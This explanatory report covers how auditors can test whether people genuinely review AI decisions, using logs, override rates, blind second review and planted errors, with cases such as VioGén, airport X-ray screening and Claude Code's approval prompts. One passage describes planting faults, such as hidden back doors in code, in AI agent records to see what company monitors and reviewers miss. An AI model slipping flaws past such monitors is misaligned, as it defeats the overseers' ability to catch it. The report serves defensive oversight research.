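A few thousand log entries often show how carefully a reviewer works, though a single entry rarely does. Review times, opened files and changed decisions are behavioural traces, data that people leave as a by-product of their work and that others can use to infer what they did. Most traces can disprove a claim of human review much more easily than prove one.

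### Decisions that were too fast

A manager who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read a 1,000-word job application, or two minutes to skim it at twice that speed. If the log shows that the manager rejected the applicant 15 seconds after opening the case, they can't have read the whole application.

A fast decision can still be proper. If the job requires a forklift licence and the CV lists none, ten seconds may be enough. An auditor should therefore estimate the minimum time a quick, experienced reviewer would need to find the relevant facts, for example by timing a few such reviewers on similar cases, and question only the decisions that took less.

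An average review time can hide rushed decisions. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds was short enough to be damning by itself, but a manager who spends 41 minutes on one application and one minute on each of nine others averages five minutes, which would raise no suspicion.

A slow decision is weaker evidence of how someone reviewed an application than a fast one, but comparing decision times with the length of the applications helps. People who read applications usually take longer over 2,000 words than over 500. If a manager takes about four minutes whatever the length, the manager is probably looking only at the score or at one short part of each application.

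### Unopened files and bursts of approvals

If a manager never opened the application, they can only have based the decision on what the main screen showed, which may be little more than the AI's score. Whether they opened it is simpler to check than how long they spent reading, and a failure to open it is harder to explain away. If the manager did open it, an auditor should check that they did so before deciding.

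Records of when files were opened also help to interpret bursts of approvals. Suppose a manager approves 60 rejections in an eight-hour day, all of them between 4:50 and 5 p.m. The daily average is a reasonable-looking eight minutes per case, but the approvals came ten seconds apart. The manager may have read applications all day and submitted the decisions together at the end. If so, the log will show files being opened from the morning onwards. If it shows none opened before 4:50, the manager had an average of only about ten seconds to read each application.

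### Reviewers who get similar cases

Comparing reviewers works best when the system assigns cases at random, because each reviewer then gets about the same mix. Suppose Smith and Jones each receive 1,000 cases, and Smith changes the AI's decision in 40 of them but Jones in two. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference, so for at least about 38 people in every 1,000, the result depended on who handled the case.

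The comparison doesn't show who was right. Jones may be approving everything, or Smith may be changing decisions that were correct. If the company gives its hardest cases to Smith, both may be doing their jobs well. A similar number of changes isn't reassuring either, because two reviewers who approve everything will both make no changes.

### Working out how many errors reviewers caught

The override rate is the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers change. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and reviewers change 12, an override rate of 0.12%. The company might cite this as evidence that its AI is excellent, and a critic might cite it as evidence that nobody is checking. Readers can't judge either claim without knowing how often the AI makes mistakes.

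To find out, an auditor can draw a random sample of the AI's original proposals and ask experts to decide those cases afresh. Suppose they find that the AI errs in 5% of cases. About 500 of the 10,000 decisions were then wrong. Even if all 12 changes were right, the reviewers caught at most 12 of the 500 errors, or 2.4%. With r for the override rate and e for the AI's error rate,

$$\text{share of errors caught} \le \frac{r}{e} = \frac{0.0012}{0.05} = 0.024$$

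The same 12 changes could also be the work of perfect reviewers, if the AI made hardly any mistakes.

| AI's error rate | Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Most that 12 changes can have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 24% |
| 1% | 100 | 12% |
| 5% | 500 | 2.4% |

The sample doesn't have to be large. If the experts find 20 errors in 400 cases, the AI's true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. The reviewers caught at most 4% of the errors if the rate is 3%, and at most 1.5% if it is 8%, so the conclusion is the same.

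The experts must not see the AI's answer before they give their own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI that writes and tests software, points out that a person who reads the AI's answer first is no longer an independent check. Experts who had seen the AI's answers would probably agree with too many of them, which would make the AI look more accurate and the reviewers more effective than they are.

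The calculation also needs decisions with a right answer. There is often a right answer about whether an insurance policy covers a treatment, but there may not be one about whether an applicant deserves an interview. Two good recruiters could disagree about 5% of applicants without either making a mistake. The auditor can have two experts judge each case separately and count only the cases in which both disagree with the AI.

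### Why a high override rate can be a bad sign

Suppose two teams are each given 10,000 AI decisions to review, each with two possible outcomes, such as accept or reject. The AI is wrong in 500 cases, and each team changes 495 decisions. The first team reads the cases, while the second chooses which decisions to change at random so that it appears to be working.

| | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
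| Wrong decisions corrected | 400 | 25 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 95 | 470 |
| Errors after review | 195 | 945 |

Both teams have an override rate of 4.95%, but the careful team removes more than half of the errors and the random team nearly doubles them. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

Regulators have sometimes encouraged people to interpret the override rate on its own. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that guidance from European and British data protection regulators warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. Green objects that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that people regularly need to overrule. This is a good argument against setting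 a minimum override rate. But a very low rate is still a reason to measure the AI's errors, because reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of decisions they overrode.

### Nobody looked, or somebody trusted the AI

A reviewer who never opens the cases and one who reads every case carefully but then defers to the AI will both change almost nothing. An organisation that sees only the override rate can't tell them apart, but other records of their work can help.

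| Trace | Reviewer did not look | Reviewer looked but deferred |
|---|---|---|
| File | Often unopened | Opened before the decision |
| Time | Very short, or the same for every file | Long enough, and longer for longer files |
| Override rate | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Reviewer's own view, recorded before the AI's proposal appears | Missing or careless | Sometimes differs from the AI's, but the reviewer gives way |

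The last trace exists only if the system hides the AI's proposal at first. Suppose reviewers' first opinions differ from the AI's proposal in 120 of 1,000 cases, but they keep their own view in only ten of those after seeing the proposal. They formed their own opinions, then deferred to the AI in 110 cases. Asking for a first opinion in every case would use up much of the time that the AI saves the company, but a random sample would be enough to measure deference.

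Deferring to the AI can be reasonable. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer alone would be right 85% of the time, a reviewer with no special information about the case should accept the AI's answer. This isn't dishonest, but the company still can't claim that its reviewers catch the AI's errors.

People and machines may also find the same cases difficult. Ghanem uses an older result from software engineering to show why this matters. If b is the chance that the AI gets a particular case wrong and t the chance that the reviewer would miss an error in it, the share of all cases in which an error gets past both is

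$$P = \overline{b} \times \overline{t} + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

where the bars mean averages over all cases and the covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer would miss an error in 20% of cases on average. If the failures were unrelated, errors would survive in 1% of cases. But if the AI's errors fall mostly in cases that are also hard for people, the reviewer might miss 80% of them, and errors would survive in 4% of cases. A company that tests its reviewers on easy mistakes will therefore overestimate how many of the AI's real mistakes they catch.

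These problems need different remedies. If reviewers aren't opening files, a company can hire more reviewers or supervise them better. Deference to the AI is harder to fix because it affects reviewers who are already making an effort.

### What research had found by 2022

Green's review brought together much of the early evidence on deference. It covered 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 laws or proposed laws, and compared the oversight they required with research on what people do. Green concluded that the great majority of studies suggested people could not reliably perform that oversight.

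Some of the studies found that people trusted the AI too much. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias persisted even after researchers trained people and told them to verify the machine's output. Explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more.

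American judges, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that assessed whether defendants could safely be released before trial, but mostly to detain people the algorithm had rated as safe to release. In several places, they were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. An auditor who looked only at override rates would have missed both patterns and seen judges who seemed independent.

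Green also cites an exception, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. So people can do this job in some settings, and an organisation's claim that its own reviewers do it could be true. But given Green's review, the organisation should have to produce evidence.

### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

A more recent test concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer and may ask a person for permission. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", with people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for most subscribers. In this mode a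 program called a classifier screens the agent's commands instead.

Anthropic compared the classifier with human testers. According to the software vendor Hyrax, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Even with the comparison's limitations, 13.6% doesn't look like effective oversight. The drop is what one would expect if people tire of approving things, although it could partly reflect differences between testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones. Anthropic also published the comparison to justify replacing human approval, so it had an interest in the outcome. The 89% figure doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier blocked, which matters because a program that blocked everything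 would score 100%.

The company's data on ordinary use show why approval rates are hard to interpret without such a test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and acknowledges that most of these are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure). Users would then reject 300 of every 10,000 commands, though only ten would be dangerous. They would seem very cautious, but at the testers' rate they would stop only one or two of the ten dangerous ones. Most of their rejections would have other causes, such as wanting the agent to do the task differently.

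Earlier in 2026 the approval rate was 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Rejections therefore fell from 7% to 3% of prompts within months. The approval rate alone can't show whether users became less careful, the agent became better, or the more cautious users changed their settings.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that programmers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. That is plausible, though a plan also gives people much more to disagree with than a single command does. A rejected plan also wasn't necessarily dangerous. The contrast suggests that companies might get better oversight by asking people to make fewer, larger decisions.

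### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spain's police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers questions about the case, such as whether the man used a weapon or is extremely jealous. The software weights the answers, adds them up and assigns a risk level, which determines how much police protection the woman gets.

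*Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reports that officers kept the software's score in 95% of cases. Eticas' English summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes that "this decision is being left to an algorithm".

But the 95% comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, a date that the English summary leaves out. Eticas didn't measure it, and the interior ministry refused its request for the original data. The ministry has since changed the form and the scoring several times. In 2015 the software put 68% of active cases in its lowest risk category, compared with 45% in 2021. The 95% is therefore not good evidence of what Spanish police do today.

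The audit also gives the figure both as 95% of cases and as 95% of officers. If every officer raised the score in one case out of 20, all of them might be using their judgement, but if 95% of officers never raised it, most would be passing on the software's result.

The rules make the override rate even harder to interpret. The ministry's current protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. It states that the officer supervises and makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software. But officers can only raise the risk level, which protects women from officers who don't take the danger seriously. An officer who thinks the level is too high has to leave it, and the case then looks the same as one in which the officer agreed.

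Officers also influence the score before they see it, by answering the questions. Under the same protocol, they can fill in the form again as often as necessary before the case goes to court, normally within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police report. An officer who disagrees with the result could therefore change an answer instead of overriding the score. An auditor would have to compare the versions of the form to find out how often this happens.

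Readers would need the software's error rate to interpret even an up-to-date override rate. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a study that put the software's accuracy between 0.658 and 0.8, measured by the area under the curve. This is the chance that the software gave a higher score to a randomly chosen woman whose attacker struck again than to one whose attacker didn't. It would rank between 20% and 34% of such pairs in the wrong order. Officers could correct these errors only if they knew something that the form didn't capture.

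AlgorithmWatch also reports that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after going to the police had been in the two lowest categories. About 94% of all active cases were in those categories in 2015, so the score seems to have barely distinguished the women who died from everyone else. Fifteen deaths are too few to be sure, and police protection may have saved some of the women with higher scores. In 2019 the ministry added a separate calculation of the risk of homicide.

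According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid that her husband regularly beat her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband later killed her. An auditor can't tell from an unchanged score whether the officer considered her account and agreed with the software or simply accepted the result. Eticas recommends that officers add a written justification to the score, which an auditor could at least compare with the facts of the case.

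### How staff can game the measures

Review times and override rates are most reliable when reviewers don't know they are being judged by them. Once an employer sets a target, staff can meet it without doing the work. If every case must take at least five minutes, a reviewer can open ten files at once, wait five minutes and approve them all. If at least 5% of decisions must change, a reviewer can correct a spelling mistake in 5% of the case notes and record each correction as an override.

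Trivial changes waste time, but a target for real changes can do harm because reviewers can meet it by reversing decisions at random. That nearly doubles the number of errors, as it did for the random team.

| Trace | How to fake it | What could expose the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Leave files open | Times that overlap, or add up to more than the hours worked |
| File opened | Open it and close it again | Later pages that the reviewer never reached |
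| No bursts | Approve one case every few minutes | No activity in the files between approvals |
| Override rate | Make trivial or random changes | Experts who find that the changes corrected no errors |

Checking several traces together makes a review harder to fake. A reviewer can easily leave a file open for six minutes, but would have to plan ahead to leave long files open for longer than short ones, scroll through each and avoid overlaps. Software could do this automatically, so even a convincing pattern does not prove that the review was genuine.

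A record of correct overrides is the hardest trace to fake, provided the overrides are confirmed by experts who don't know what the AI or the reviewer decided. A reviewer can only produce such a record by doing the job, which is to find the AI's real errors. The record is also one of the most expensive traces to collect, and if the AI rarely errs, there may be too few overrides to judge any reviewer. Auditors can avoid this shortage by planting errors, because they decide how many to plant.

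### What monitoring costs the reviewers

This monitoring takes away some of reviewers' privacy and may worsen their working conditions. When an employer times every case, reviewers have a reason to rush the difficult ones or spend longer than necessary on the easy ones. An expert who recognises a familiar problem in 20 seconds may look negligent, and a reviewer who reads slowly because of a disability may look inefficient.

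Monitoring will also cast suspicion on honest reviewers. Suppose 20 of a company's 200 reviewers skip their cases, and a test based on speed flags 80% of them but also 5% of the others. It flags 16 reviewers who skip cases and nine who don't, so 36% of those flagged have done nothing wrong. An auditor should therefore look at a flagged reviewer's cases before any discipline is considered.

Fast decisions may also be the employer's fault. A reviewer who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without a break. Green warns that human oversight shifts responsibility from the managers who design a system to front-line staff with little power over it. Ranking individual reviewers by speed could make this worse. To test a company's claim, an auditor can usually start by comparing a whole team's caseload with its paid hours. If those hours were too few to read the files,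 the auditor doesn't need data on individual reviewers' speed.

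## What can spot checks and planted errors show?

Besides studying logs and behavioural traces, an auditor can test reviewers directly by watching them, deciding their cases again, asking them about recent decisions, or giving them wrong AI outputs to catch.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced observation | Whether reviewers open and read cases on an ordinary day | Mistakes by people who read carefully |
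| Blind second review of a random sample | Whether the final decisions were right | Whether the first reviewer looked at the case |
| Private interviews about recent decisions | Whether reviewers understood the cases and felt free to disagree with the AI | Anything they have forgotten or want to hide |
| Planted errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody planted |

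### Watching without warning

An inspector who arrives unannounced sees the caseload and the pace of work before managers can change them. But reviewers will probably take more care once they notice the inspector, as hospital staff did when an auditor was in view. To detect this, the inspector can copy the decision log on arrival. If reviewers spent 20 seconds on each case in the two hours before the visit and four minutes in the two hours after it, the difference is better evidence than anything the inspector sees in person.

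Secret observation avoids the problem, but it may measure the wrong thing. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, used to send evaluators through its checkpoints in secret about 640 times a year. Their checklists recorded whether staff followed procedure, but not whether they detected weapons. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, scores generally stayed above 80% from 2009 to 2014. Yet in 2015 the TSA retrained almost all its screeners because of what another watchdog had found in its own covert tests.

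### How many cases to sample

Suppose reviewers rubber-stamp a share s of all decisions. A randomly chosen decision then has a chance of 1 − s of having had a genuine review, and the chance that n such decisions all had one is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one rubber-stamped decision, that figure must be 0.05 or less, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-s)}$$

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises all rubber-stamped decisions on sight. If the inspector recognises only a share q of them, s × q replaces s.

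| Share rubber-stamped | Sample needed if the inspector recognises all of them | Sample needed if the inspector recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The sample must also be random, because 59 files a manager picked prove almost nothing. In hiring, low-scoring applicants need a full sample of their own, because the ICO found that managers often skip them.

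If all 59 reviews look genuine, the auditor can be fairly confident that reviewers rubber-stamp less than 5% of decisions. In a company that rejects 10,000 people a year, that could still be almost 500 people. If three of the 59 are rubber-stamped, the company's claim to review every decision is false, but the sample is too small to show precisely how common rubber-stamping is, since the true share could be from about 2% to 14%.

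### Deciding the same cases again

In a blind second review, another qualified person decides the case from the original file without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, uses blind review for some firearms cases. Its second examiners can normally see the first examiner's notes and conclusions. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the laboratory hid this information, the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 cases and resolved all eight by discussion. The paper gives no disagreement rate for ordinary checks, so it can't show how many of the eight an ordinary check would have missed.

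A high rate of agreement between the first and second reviewers doesn't prove that the first reviewers were careful. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the first reviewers approve everything, a perfect second reviewer will agree with 95% of their decisions. The auditor should therefore concentrate on the cases the AI got wrong.

If an AI errs in 5% of cases, a random sample of 400 decisions contains about 20 errors. If the first reviewers corrected 15 of them, they caught 75%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%. If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, the auditor has to sample about 2,000 decisions to find 20 errors.

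### Asking reviewers to explain themselves

Interviews can reveal, at little expense, that people didn't do the checks they were supposed to do. Lawyers, for example, got bank employees to admit under oath that they hadn't checked the foreclosure documents they signed. An inspector could question someone who reviews an AI's decisions about five cases picked at random from those the reviewer decided in the past two days. The inspector would ask what the reviewer remembers of each case, then reopen the file and ask which facts mattered and what would have changed the decision.

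A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day will have forgotten most of them, so being unable to explain one decision proves little. With the file open, the same reviewer may think of a good reason that played no part in the original decision. The inspector should therefore compare the reviewer's explanations with the log. If a reviewer says a gap in the CV was decisive but the log shows they never opened it, the explanation is false, even if the reviewer believes it.

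Interviews are more useful for learning about pressure from managers. Poland's employment advisers knew that some of their managers discouraged or forbade overrides, which an auditor could not have learned from the case files alone. Reviewers will probably speak more freely if no manager is present and the inspector, not the employer, chooses whom to interview. The inspector should talk to enough reviewers that the employer can't trace a remark to one person.

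### Planting errors that look real

A planted error is a case with a known wrong AI output that an auditor puts in the reviewers' queue to see whether they catch it. The method is older than modern AI. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the test organisers know but do not disclose, alongside samples from real patients. ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO does not expect every organisation to do this.

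Planted errors should resemble the ones the AI makes. An auditor can start with mistakes uncovered by appeals or a blind second review, and copy their pattern into new cases. Experts should then check each planted error. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find flaws in machine-learning experiments, human reviewers saw the original design and the altered one side by side and chose the sounder one. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judged whether it was fair and consequential. Auditors could use the same procedure to discard planted errors that are trivial or impossible to detect.

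Planted errors should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. Human reviewers may have the same weakness, in which case a test made up only of wrong statements would overstate how well they catch errors. In hiring, a tester could remove one of the applicant's qualifications from an AI summary.

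Hiding the plants is harder than it sounds. Between 2015 and 2018 the Houston laboratory completed 901 planted cases, and its analysts recognised 51 of them as tests (6%). In the drugs section they recognised 31 of 284 (11%). Hundl and colleagues list what gave the cases away:

- The handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer.
- Several blood samples with consecutive case numbers arrived together.
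- Fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody would hold one.
- A gun came from the laboratory's own collection.

The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who correctly spotted a planted case and charged $1 for a wrong guess. This gave staff a reason to report the plants they recognised, which helped the organisers improve the disguise and count how often it failed. One examiner correctly identified a planted case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

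In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, American forensic laboratories made more false matches and missed more true matches on disguised samples than on declared tests.

A planted error must also not harm anyone. In hiring, it is safest to use an invented applicant, because no real person can then be wrongly rejected. If the auditor changes the AI's score for a real applicant, the software must withhold the result until the auditor has restored the correct score and a reviewer has decided again. Where even a short delay could be dangerous, such as when police assess the risk of domestic violence, it is better to use only invented cases.

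Auditors must also keep planted items out of statistics and other records. Houston used invented identities in a local fingerprint database and kept its mock evidence out of the national databases for DNA and ballistics.

### What a score of 45 out of 60 means

If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%. Luck affects any such result, and Wilson's formula gives a range for the true rate:

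$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate (0.75), n is the number of planted errors (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 63% to 84%. If reviewers caught 180 out of 240, it would narrow to 69% to 80%, so planting four times as many errors roughly halves its width. Sixty planted errors are enough to refute a company's claim that its reviewers catch 95% of errors, but not to distinguish a team that catches 70% from one that catches 80%.

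The catch rate also depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. Suppose reviewers caught 29 of 30 easy errors but only 16 of 30 hard ones. They would then catch about 62% of the AI's real errors if four-fifths of those were hard, and about 88% if four-fifths were easy. An auditor should therefore report the results for each level of difficulty.

A reviewer who rejected every AI output would catch all the planted errors. To rule this out, Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend also counting false alarms on cases known to be correct. They combine the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity:

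$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Reviewers who catch 75% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct cases have a d′ of about 2.3. If they catch the same share of errors but wrongly flag 40% of correct cases, d′ falls to 0.9. If they flag correct and incorrect outputs equally often, d′ is zero, meaning they do no better than guessing.

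Results also depend on how the auditor scores "don't know". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners in Houston passed every planted firearms case, never declaring a false match or ruling out a true one. But of the 529 comparisons where the correct answer was either a match or a non-match, they called 225 (43%) inconclusive, and the laboratory counted these as satisfactory. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so many of these answers were probably reasonable. Even so, an examiner who called everything inconclusive would never have made what the laboratory counts as an error. The same problem could arise if a company gives its reviewers credit for passing difficult cases to someone else.

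An auditor can check whether the planted errors were too easy to catch by comparing them with real ones. Ghanem proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI. If reviewers miss 15 of 60 planted errors (25%) and a blind second review finds that they missed 10 of 20 real ones (50%), the ratio is 2. Their 75% catch rate on planted errors would then overstate how well they catch real ones, although 20 real errors are too few to be sure.

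### Fake guns in the X-ray machine

Airports have used planted errors for 25 years. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described its introduction in the US. By 2003 the TSA wasn't using it, but *Airport Passenger Screening*, a GAO report from that year, says the agency planned to activate it fully in October with many more images.

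TIP systems typically add a fake item to the on-screen images of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the software immediately reveals whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the image again without it, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The fake item exists only on the screen, so nothing has to be withdrawn afterwards.

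*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the most thorough study of these scores. It analysed 1.2 million fake items shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. It also used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of these items. Those with better threat image projection (TIP) scores also did better in the covert tests, and an increase of one standard deviation in the TIP score raised the odds of finding the real item by almost half.

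TIP therefore distinguishes better screeners from worse ones, at least at this airport. But screeners scored higher on TIP than on the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of fake items should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats. The same probably applies to anyone who reviews an AI's decisions, so a company shouldn't present its staff's score on planted errors as the share of real errors they catch.

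Judging one person takes many planted errors. At the start of the study, a screener had to see about 93 fake items before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than luck. By the end, the number had risen to 189, because nearly everyone was scoring high and the remaining differences were small. The researchers recommend a stricter standard of at least 80% if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Meeting that standard took 159 items at the start and 324 at the end. A person who reviews 40 AI decisions a day, 2% of them planted, would need about 200 working days to see 159 planted errors. Most employers could therefore use planted errors to judge a team but not an individual.

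Critics have also questioned how realistic the images are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 TIP images to 83 screeners. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Screeners found these misaligned items more easily, but this had little effect on the overall score. The researchers estimate that without the misaligned items, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of fake items instead of 11.7%. The problem was much more common among loose items in a tray than inside bags, so choosing fuller bags would avoid much of it.

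Screeners' familiarity with the test images may matter more. Scores rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every object, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Screeners saw an average of 345 fake items every six months, so they must have seen the same objects repeatedly.

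Managers can distort the results too. The TSA removes images that nearly everyone detects and reviews those that screeners often miss, in case they are unrealistically difficult. This is sensible, but an organisation that wanted a better score could drop its hardest planted errors on the same grounds. GAO also found that almost 14% of US airports submitted no TIP results in 2013. The software had been switched off for long periods on some new machines because of compatibility problems, and the TSA had no process for identifying airports with missing results.

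### Planted errors in AI-assisted work

Researchers have planted errors to study how people work with AI, as in the experiments with radiologists and with Anthropic's testers. These experiments show that a problem exists, but not how well reviewers at a particular hospital or company do their daily work.

AI companies have tested their automated monitors more than the staff who review what the monitors flag. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has planted faults of varying severity in records of real AI agents' work to see what monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI misses. But in Apollo's report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. They want companies to measure the share of planted flaws, such as a hidden back door in a piece of code, that get past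 both the software and the people. They also propose giving senior staff flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring how many the staff override.

Where the auditor plants the flaws determines what the test measures. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. If an auditor scatters flaws across all the agents' work, hardly any will reach a person. That would be a fair test of the whole system, but it wouldn't measure how carefully the reviewers work. To test the reviewers, the auditor has to put flaws among the 50 records they review. If 5% of those records were planted, the rate Houston aims for, planting 60 would take about 24 weeks.

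### Why a good score may not last

People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, and TIP is partly meant to counteract this by making threats seem less rare. This helps if the planting continues indefinitely, but it distorts a short test. If an AI errs in 1% of cases and an auditor plants errors in another 5%, reviewers meet six times as many errors as usual and may become more suspicious until the test ends.

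An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar effect in an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs for planted wrong figures. Errors were in 30% of the briefs, but when the researchers told the reviewer the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief. This suggests that companies that use AI to check AI should test the reviewing AI at realistic error rates too, though it isn't evidence about people.

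Reviewers may also lose skills between tests. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. Gan and Gan recommend repeating the tests over time, with and without the AI's help. If reviewers do well alone but badly with the AI, they are probably deferring to it. If they do badly both ways, they may lack the skill or the time to find the errors.

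Repeated tests can miss a gradual decline. With 60 planted errors in each test, a fall in the share caught from 75% to 65% could easily be chance, and only a drop of about 17 percentage points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Planting a few errors every week and combining the results over several months would give a more precise figure, and reviewers would never know that the test was over. But a change in the work, such as halving the review team or installing a new version of the AI, can make even a recent score obsolete, and the auditor then has to start counting again.

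## Who should do the checking?

An outside auditor could run all of these tests, but the company that claims human oversight usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who hired factories' auditors and then measured the pollution themselves.

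### Auditors who worked for the factory

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory picks and pays the auditor.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that regulators, auditors and factories, when asked, all agreed that the audits were unreliable, despite the system's safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

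Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices, many auditors probably never took some of the readings they reported.

A regulator could apply the same price test to audits of human oversight. A blind second review of 400 decisions takes about 67 hours if two experts each spend five minutes on every decision, which comes to $4,000 at $60 an hour. An auditor who charges $1,000 for that review is probably skipping part of it.

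### What changed when the factory lost its choice

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them, chosen at random, in the ordinary system. For the other 233 they changed several things at once:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
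- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the colleges also repeated readings at factories in the ordinary system, whose auditors had not expected these checks. The table combines the study's estimates for all pollutants.

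| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat visits | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Share of auditors' clean readings that were false | 34% | 8% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. The last row is based on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean factory as dirty.

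The 34% happens to match the estimate for Norwegian importers that filled in their own audit forms. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a share of readings and the second is a share of firms. But a clean result from an auditor the factory had hired seems to have been little more reliable than a self-report.

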